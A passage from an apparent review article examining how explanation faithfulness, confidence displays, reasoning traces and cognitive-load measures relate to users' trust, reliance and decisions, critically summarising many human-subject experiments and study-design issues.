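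In one task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the image background. People who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common explanation method, correctly predicted 82% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 62% for people who had seen no heatmaps. In another task, which used two families of leaves, three other methods helped people predict the classifier's decisions, but Grad-CAM did not. No method helped in the last task, which used two species of fox.

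Deletion scores did not predict these results. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by that measure. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. For example, marking a fox's ear does not tell a person whether the ear's shape or colour mattered. Consistent with this explanation, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike.

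*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods in a study of 166 people, using user ratings, tests of understanding and computed metrics. The best method differed by kind of evaluation.

These comparisons cannot isolate faithfulness, because methods differ in many other ways. For example, people may learn more from a heatmap with a smooth blob than from one with scattered dots because the blob is easier to read, even if the dots are more faithful. Comparing only a handful of methods also gives few data points for a correlation. Colin and colleagues' results therefore show that a better deletion score does not guarantee a more useful heatmap, but they do not show that faithfulness is unimportant. Baer and colleagues' experiment, which changed only the position of the heatmap, is better evidence that faithfulness matters.

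In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) avoided part of this problem by comparing images within each method. They asked 320 laypeople to accept a classifier's correct labels for photographs and reject its wrong ones, so participants' accuracy is close to a measure of appropriate reliance. The strongest correlation between a heatmap's score and this accuracy was 0.22, and most were near zero.

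But the scores measured how well the heatmap matched a box a person had drawn around the object. This tests plausibility, so the study provides little evidence about faithfulness. The researchers also calculated the correlations only for images the classifier had labelled correctly. On those images, people are accurate whenever they accept the label, so the correlations can't show whether better heatmaps help people notice the classifier's mistakes.

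Nguyen and colleagues also found that heatmaps added little to a confidence score. On everyday photographs, including some altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence score alone and 72.6% when they also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Showing three similar training images instead of heatmaps raised accuracy to 76.1%. On photographs of dog breeds, which are harder for laypeople to identify, showing similar training images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

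### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if this mushroom had smelled of almonds, the model would have called it edible". In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 such explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. These ratings measure perceived quality and do not show whether participants understood the explanations.

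The researchers compared the average ratings with seven metrics, including how many features the explanation changed and how large the changes were. Across all 85 explanations, only one metric, called "trust score", correlated significantly with overall quality (0.31). It measures how much closer the altered case lies to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class, and does not measure users' trust. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. Models that combined several metrics also predicted ratings poorly.

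Some correlations were stronger within a single dataset but did not hold in the others. In the mushroom dataset, several metrics correlated negatively with quality ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. The correlations were mostly positive for obesity, and none was significant for heart disease. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because 1 was the best rating on the questionnaire and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations.

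This study provides limited evidence about faithfulness. Every counterfactual in it changed the model's prediction, so each was true of the model in that basic sense, and most of the metrics describe other qualities, such as brevity. The metric closest to faithfulness is completeness, which measures whether the explanation changes the features the model relied on most. It also had almost no overall correlation with the ratings.

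### Faithfulness and trust

More faithful explanations could help people understand a model without making them trust it more. If the model is poor, a faithful explanation may well lower their trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) measured both trust and reliance in a study of classifiers that detect offensive tweets, with valid answers from 286 of 327 participants.

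The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and each came with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. Faithful explanations highlighted the four words in each tweet that most influenced the classifier, and unfaithful ones highlighted four random words. As a check, the researchers ran the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. The classifiers gave the same verdict as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time with the influential words, compared with 72% to 77% with the random words.

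Participants labelled 15 tweets alone, then again with the classifier's labels visible. The table shows their average trust on a 19-item questionnaire and how often they switched to the classifier's label when they could.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Trust (1 to 5) | Switches to right labels | Switches to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
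| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected users' trust more than its explanations did. Faithful highlights did not make users trust the worst classifier, but it was wrong about almost every tweet, which made it easy to distrust. Most people can also judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, so users could see how accurate the classifier was. People who can't check the answer themselves, such as someone who can't diagnose a mole, may have to depend more on the explanation.

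Highlights never raised reported trust. With the 76%-accurate classifier, random highlights significantly lowered trust, while faithful highlights left it unchanged. With the 97%-accurate classifier, both kinds lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even faithful highlights can disappoint people because a classifier's statistical cues often make little sense to them.

With the 97% classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but switched to wrong labels least often. Those who saw faithful highlights switched to wrong labels six times as often as those who saw none, which suggests that the highlights made them easier to persuade without helping them recognise mistakes. But this classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each group of roughly 30 people had very few chances to follow a wrong label. With the 76% classifier, which made more mistakes,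 the rates of switching to wrong labels were almost identical.

In other experiments, adding an explanation raised trust or reliance. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), all three formats tested on 213 people led to higher trust scores than no explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that counterfactuals giving a range of values increased reliance, but only when participants could see all the relevant features. Neither experiment varied faithfulness, so they don't show whether making an explanation more faithful affects trust or reliance.

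Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the faithfulness of explanations in a study of 30 people who predicted students' grades (*Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*). Reported trust did not differ significantly between faithful explanations, unfaithful ones and none. The share of appropriate decisions was higher with either kind of explanation than without one, but again did not differ between the two kinds. The paper calls this share "behaviour-based trust", although it measures how well people decided rather than how much they trusted the system. Each person made only two decisions per condition, and the instructions apparently gave them the true importance of each feature, which would have made a misleading explanation easy to ignore.

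The evidence that clearly wrong explanations harm decisions is stronger. Baer and colleagues review three experiments in which false or illogical explanations made people less accurate at tasks such as identifying birds and architectural styles. In the architecture study, people also did worse when they later worked without the AI. But these explanations were wrong about the bird or the building, and such an explanation can still be faithful if it accurately describes a model's mistaken reasoning.

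### When users can see how faithful an explanation is

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) studied how telling users an explanation's faithfulness affects their trust in the model. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors heatmaps of butterflies and chest X-rays, each with a faithfulness score near 0 or near 1. Some heatmaps marked the features that an expert would use, and others marked irrelevant areas. For each image, participants rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). This rating measures trust, though a recommendation is also close to an intention to act.

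Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on whether the heatmap agrees with what they know. The finding about experts is well supported. Doctors' ratings were higher when the heatmap marked the right part of an X-ray, by 1.81 points if the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 points if it was low.

The finding about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of four comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither of the two on X-rays was. The one significant result (p = 0.0008) meets the threshold given by the paper's own formula (0.05/36, or 0.0014), but not the 0.0001 printed in the paper. The largest estimated effect of faithfulness was among doctors, who rated sensible-looking X-ray heatmaps 0.82 points higher when the faithfulness score was high, but this was not significant either.

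Doctors are right to reject a model if a faithful heatmap shows that it used the wrong part of the lung. Applying the same reasoning to an unfaithful heatmap is a mistake, because such a heatmap gives almost no information about which part the model used. The 1.11-point difference shows that doctors made this mistake even when they could see the low faithfulness score. One wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats", referring to that score.

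## Explanations written by language models

Written explanations are harder to score for faithfulness than heatmaps, because they don't mark parts of the input that researchers can delete to see whether the model's answer changes. A language model might explain its answer by saying that a lesion has an irregular border. The border may be irregular, and that may be a good reason to suspect melanoma, but it may still have had no influence on the answer.

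A reasoning trace is step-by-step text that the model generates before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer. A justification written after the answer cannot affect it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that the supporting details in a chatbot's response describe why the answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model gave it.

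### Tests of faithfulness for prose

One kind of test changes the input and checks whether the stated reason changes too. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint, such as a remark that an expert chose C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. If this happens on 100 questions and the explanation mentions the hint on 30 of them, the model scores 30%. The test covers only the influences that the researcher planted, so a high score doesn't prove that the model discloses other influences on its answers.

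Another kind of test changes the reasoning trace itself. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence from a trace, kept the others and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They defined influence as follows:

sentence c influences sentence t if M(q, earlier sentences without c) differs in meaning from M(q, all earlier sentences)

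M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and q is the question. The researchers turned off random sampling, so only the removal could change the next sentence. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change, and ratings of 8 or more counted as no change.

In one experiment, 80 people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving simple arithmetic problems. For each question, participants chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

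The correct choices were often surprising. In one trace, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" stopped the model from writing "Each sprint is 60 meters" at a certain point, but the model could still have stated the length a sentence later and reached the same total. The experiment therefore shows that people cannot predict how a trace unfolds from sentence to sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand what led to the final answer. Levy and colleagues also did not measure trust or reliance.

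### Whether reasoning traces expose wrong answers

A 2026 experiment on false trust tested whether written explanations help people who cannot check an answer themselves. Participants recruited online judged an AI's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a demanding engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct. Participants could earn a $2 bonus, less 25 cents for each wrong judgement. Each person saw one of five displays, and the reported percentages imply about 24 people per group.

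| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| After-the-fact justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Justifications made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, although the increase was larger for right ones. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw traces judged answers as accurately as people who saw the two-sided display. The researchers conclude that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided display improves their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The first conclusion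 fits the results for justifications better than those for traces.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided display, which matters most when a wrong answer has serious consequences. But the groups were small, and the difference from showing the answer alone was about seven judgements out of 96, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that none of the displays made people good at this task, since even with arguments on both sides they accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

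People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they said the trace had not helped, 67% were correct, because most of the answers that came with those traces were wrong.

### Errors and tone in reasoning chains

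In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning, whereas the entrance-exam experiment used wrong answers. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a chain of reasoning for the verdict. The researchers started with chains they had checked for errors, left some intact, and gave each of the others one flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" to hedge and "definitely" to sound confident.

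Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

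Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, whatever the flaws in the reasoning. The two were closely correlated (0.82), but participants were not indifferent to flaws, since contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point. The main difficulty was noticing the flaws. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 if they reported an error and 3.12 if they did not, which is close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

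Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and the most common one when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a reader can fill in an obvious step without thinking of it as an error. Asking about errors first probably made participants more critical than they would be in ordinary use.

Tone affected error reports but not trust:

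| Tone | Reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

The drop from neutral to confident was significant, but a researcher who measured only trust would have missed it, as with the miscalibrated scores in the city-photograph experiment. These rates apparently include the sound chains, since the three kinds of flawed chain alone average about 58%. A confident tone may therefore make people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

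A yes-or-no question also cannot show whether people found the actual flaw. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines error detection to include locating the faulty step.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with other kinds of help in three experiments with university students. The first two used visual puzzles that involve working out the missing panel of a pattern.

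In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

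The second experiment had 100 participants in five groups. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for all the options. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people recovered from an AI error by rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one. People recovered in 16.2% of cases with a written explanation and 37.5% with probabilities.

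That difference rests on small counts, 13 recoveries against 30, out of 80 chances each. A test across the four AI groups gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The paper therefore calls the advantage of probabilities descriptive, and reports that no display led to significantly better accuracy than the AI's answer alone.

Even a significant result would not have shown that the explanations caused the difference. The written explanations and their answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this kind. The two groups therefore saw different AI errors, and some errors are easier to recover from than others.

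In the third experiment, which used LSAT questions, written explanations did best. Each group had 20 people, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right 60% of the time.

| Display | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
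| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with the AI's explanations than with any other display, and only the group that saw them was more accurate than the AI itself, whose accuracy was 60%. The evidence on recovery is less clear because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one is probably a copying error. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between displays in either the puzzle or the LSAT experiment.

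The LSAT result may have two causes. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each sentence of an explanation with the text. The probabilities also discriminated unusually poorly between right and wrong answers, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong ones. The experiments differ in task, model and quality of explanation at once, so they cannot show which of these mattered.

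### Explanations that users can check

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that checking matters. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether its answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, even compared with no explanation. This result is based on only three explanations, and their contradictions occurred naturally, so other features of those responses may have contributed.

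The contradictions helped because readers could see them without knowing the answer. This fits the results of Park and colleagues, whose participants noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps. But readers get no such clue from an explanation that is consistent and wrong. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) tested 136 people and found that two groups without explanations did better than those who saw ChatGPT's explanations. The researchers warn that a good explanation for a wrong prediction can lead people to rely on it too much.

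### The missing link to faithfulness

Only Levy and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning whether a text reflects the model's process, and the only human outcome they tested was understanding. The other experiments here varied whether an explanation was present, whether it was correct or how it was worded. These differ from faithfulness, since both sound and flawed reasoning can be either faithful or unfaithful.

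In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had language models suggest news headlines and give various kinds of explanation, some of which the models were told to make false. When 99 people rated the responses one at a time, trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false explanations lower. But the researchers relied on the instruction to lie and, as they acknowledge, never tested whether the ordinary explanations were faithful. Most chatbot users see one response at a time, so the ratings are probably a better guide to everyday use than the rankings.

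The false-trust experiment also contains an informal comparison between justifications and traces. Participants said 83% of the time that the justifications helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But the justifications could not describe how the AI had reached its answer, because they came from a prompt that supplied the answer and asked for reasons why it was correct. The traces at least came before the answer.

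## The mental effort of using explanations and uncertainty

Users must spend time and attention on a confidence score or an explanation before it can improve their decision. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its display require.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice, not a fixed weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of a right answer, often without being aware of it, and skip the check if it does not seem worthwhile. A simplified version of this idea (the formula is not from the paper) is that checking pays if:

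chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking corrects the error × value of a right answer > cost of checking

An explanation can make an AI's answers easier to check or its errors easier to correct. A confidence score can show users where errors are likely. With score B in the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 5% of the high-scored cases and 67.5% of the low-scored ones. Checking a low-scored case is therefore 13.5 times as likely to fix an error, provided the user is equally able to correct errors in both groups.

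Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the small or medium ones. The researchers had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too, so we can't tell from their account exactly how hard a task must be before explanations help. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlights and were no better than the suggestion alone. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.

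Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its suggestions perfectly is worth an average of 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one.

The last study measured effort by how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The study adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which the two options were equally attractive. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for highlights than for written directions, a difference worth just under 2 cents.

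Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations because people can use the explanation to prove or disprove the answer. A heatmap may be just as easy to read, but a layperson cannot use it to verify a diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common explanations do not show whether a prediction is right.

### Making users think first

Designers can also add a cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that interrupts a quick decision to accept advice and prompts the user to reason about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. One made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, as in the answer-first design. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The experiment compared these with two ordinary displays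 that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
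| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Task was difficult (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| System was complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to replace. For the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, and when the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people without AI.

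The evidence is mixed for Buçinca and colleagues' claim that people disliked the designs that worked best. Participants rated the forcing functions as significantly more complex than the ordinary displays, but did not find the task more difficult. Their ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. People who trusted or liked their system more did tend to do worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation between ratings and performance doesn't show which designs people preferred.

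The benefits may also depend on the user's need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so it is unclear how much the benefit differed between them.

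*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also found no significant difference in reported load between forcing functions, this time in AI-assisted writing (p = .39). Load did differ between the writing tasks (p < .001), so the questionnaire could detect at least some differences.

### How researchers measure load

*REVELIO* (2025) points out that researchers cannot measure cognitive load directly and must infer it from other signs. The most familiar tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, used it.

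Users rate six aspects of a task, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also see each of the 15 possible pairs of aspects and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times they pick it. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that researchers often skip this step and use the plain mean, known as the raw TLX. The two methods can give quite different scores for the same invented response:

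| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 820 |

The plain mean is 240/6 = 40, and the weighted score is 820/15 = 54.7. The plain mean is lower mainly because it counts physical demand as much as mental demand, although physical demand hardly matters when reading a screen. If a new explanation raised mental demand by 10 points, the plain mean would rise by only 1.7 and the weighted score by 3.3. Researchers should therefore report the six ratings as well as the total.

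The performance rating runs from good to poor, so a 30 means the user felt fairly successful, and a user who misses this will answer the wrong way round. A display that makes users feel more successful also lowers the total score, even if they work just as hard. Users normally fill in the questionnaire after the task, so it depends on their memory and cannot show which moments were difficult.

A single question about difficulty is short enough to ask after every case, but the answer reflects the difficulty of both the case and the display. Response time is easy to record and does not interrupt the user, but it is hard to interpret. A long explanation takes longer to read even if it is simple, and a fast answer may come from someone who did not read the explanation.

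Researchers can also measure mental effort by giving users a second task at the same time and seeing how much their performance on it suffers. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read computer code, with or without access to the Gemini chatbot, while wearing a small motor on the shoulder or arm. The motor vibrated every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button each time. They then took a quiz on the code without AI.

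Students' reactions were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI. The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and a single question about difficulty showed no significant change, and quiz scores were almost identical (3.22 and 3.23 out of 4). White and colleagues conclude that students did not notice the extra effort. They may be right, but the reaction test had a better chance of detecting a difference because it produced 8,048 measurements, compared with at most 120 from each questionnaire. Students also rated the workload after the quiz, when they no longer had the AI. The extra load may have come from writing prompts or switching between screens, so the result does not show that explanations themselves are tiring.

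Eye tracking records signs of mental load during a task without giving people a second task. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) lists larger pupils as a sign of effort, longer fixations as a sign of difficulty at that point on the screen, and more frequent eye movements as a sign of searching or rereading. But the equipment needs careful calibration, and pupils also react to light, so a brighter heatmap could change pupil size even if effort stayed the same. A long look at an explanation may mean either confusion or careful checking.

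### Load with different displays

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested an uncertainty display on 120 people who corrected the boxes an AI had drawn around cars and other objects in street photographs. Half saw plain boxes, while the others saw boxes with borders coloured from blue to red, where red meant the box's position was uncertain. Each person corrected 15 images and then rated their cognitive load.

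| Measure | Plain boxes | Coloured boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct boxes | 88.28% | 88.98% |
| Time per image | 26.7 s | 24.8 s |
| Reported load | 3.23 | 3.02 |

The improvement in overlap was small but significant. The time saving was significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect a change in just the expected direction. Load did not differ significantly (p = .349), and the reported averages and standard deviations make an increase of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

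As the position of a box became more uncertain, people with coloured boxes were more likely to edit it, while people with plain boxes were less likely to. A single rating of load for the whole session could not have shown this difference. The researchers had also told the group with coloured boxes to pay special attention to the red ones, so the effect is that of the display and the instruction combined.

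In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications. To measure mental load, the study had them rate the difficulty of each application from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and four more groups saw all of this plus one of four kinds of explanation.

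When the AI's confidence was high, participants rated the decision about 0.4 points easier and had about 3.4 times the odds of agreeing with the AI. Yet the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence applications, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. The high-confidence applications may have been easier for people to judge regardless of the confidence score, since participants were also more accurate on them. Comparing these ratings with those from the group without AI would help to show whether the score itself made decisions feel easier.

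Explanations had less consistent effects. In an exploratory analysis, counterfactual explanations reduced mental load when the AI was right, although participants found them harder to understand than explanations based on feature contributions.

Cau and Spano also expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to report less load when using explanations, but found no significant difference (p = .47). The estimated difference was 0.08 points (95% confidence interval from about 0.32 points lower to 0.16 points higher), so a large difference is unlikely on this task.

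Other studies give little sign that explanations generally increase mental load. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, adding explanations lowered the NASA-TLX rating of mental demand (p < .001) and did not significantly raise the overall score in any format. These tests compared the same people with and without explanations, so practice could account for some of the drop if the explanations always came second. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that more detailed explanations generally reduced mental demand in breast cancer care, but that one kind increased it because clinicians had to work harder to interpret the new information.

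### Why load has to be read beside reliance

Mental load can be low because a display is clear or because the user has stopped checking, and high because the display is confusing or because the user is examining doubtful advice carefully. In the meal experiment, people who found the task harder tended to be better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Measuring how users respond to right and wrong advice helps distinguish these reasons for low or high load.

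| Change in load | Change in reliance | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Users reject more wrong advice and accept as much right advice | The display makes checking easier |
| Falls | Users accept more wrong advice | Users check less |
| Rises | Users reject more wrong advice and accept as much right advice | The extra effort goes into useful checking |
| Rises | Users choose no better when to follow the AI | The display costs effort without helping |

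An explanation could also reduce overreliance in one group and raise it in another, even if both report similar load. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people from the loan study and a similar study of job applications, comparing explanations of the individual case with summaries of how the model works in general. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual case reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people low in need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to 24% among people high in it. This interaction was only just significant (p = .041) and rests on 133 decisions, so it needs replication.

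None of these experiments tested whether mental effort changes with a calibration or faithfulness score. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues calibrated their uncertainty estimates but did not compare them with poorly calibrated ones, and Cau and Spano used only one model. The studies of explanations varied whether an explanation was present, its format or its level of detail, but not how accurately it reflected the model. It is therefore unknown whether improving either score makes a system less tiring to use. A more faithful explanation could take more effort to understand if the model's real reasons are complicated.

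## Designing and analysing a study that links both

A study can link a system-side measure to trust, reliance or mental effort only if the measure varies within the study. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on how they make it vary.

### Ways to vary the system property

Researchers learn most when they directly change the property they are studying and keep the rest of the display the same, as Baer and colleagues did by shifting a heatmap sideways. They generated each curve and the AI's verdict from one rule, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap would show. With a trained classifier, they would have had to estimate faithfulness, and errors in the estimate would have made its effect on users harder to measure. However, their design is less realistic, because real heatmaps go wrong in more ways than a sideways shift.

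Studies that use direct manipulation still need enough participants. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, assuming that scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. That would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.6 points. But because only some people worked out the rule, the standard deviation with fully correct heatmaps was 23.7 points. With that spread, the smallest drop in scores they could reliably detect between 100% and 85% overlap was about 10 points. They would have needed about 74 people per group to reach the planned sensitivity, which they could have learned from a pilot.

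Other researchers compare existing explanation methods, compute a faithfulness score for each method and correlate the scores with users' results. With four methods, this correlation has only four data points, and adding participants makes each point more precise but doesn't add any more points. According to the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*, a correlation based on four pairs must reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.996.

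A study that compares four methods has only four different faithfulness scores, however many people take part, and the methods differ in more than faithfulness. Giving each of, say, 240 participants the score of the method they saw and correlating across people lowers the threshold for a significant correlation to about 0.13, but it doesn't solve either problem.

Colin and colleagues had about 240 people in each image task but compared only six methods, so a correlation across methods within one task would have to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant. The ranking of the methods also changed with the task. One method tied for last on the husky and wolf task but tied for first on the leaf task. Pooling the three tasks gives 18 points, but points from the same task are not independent.

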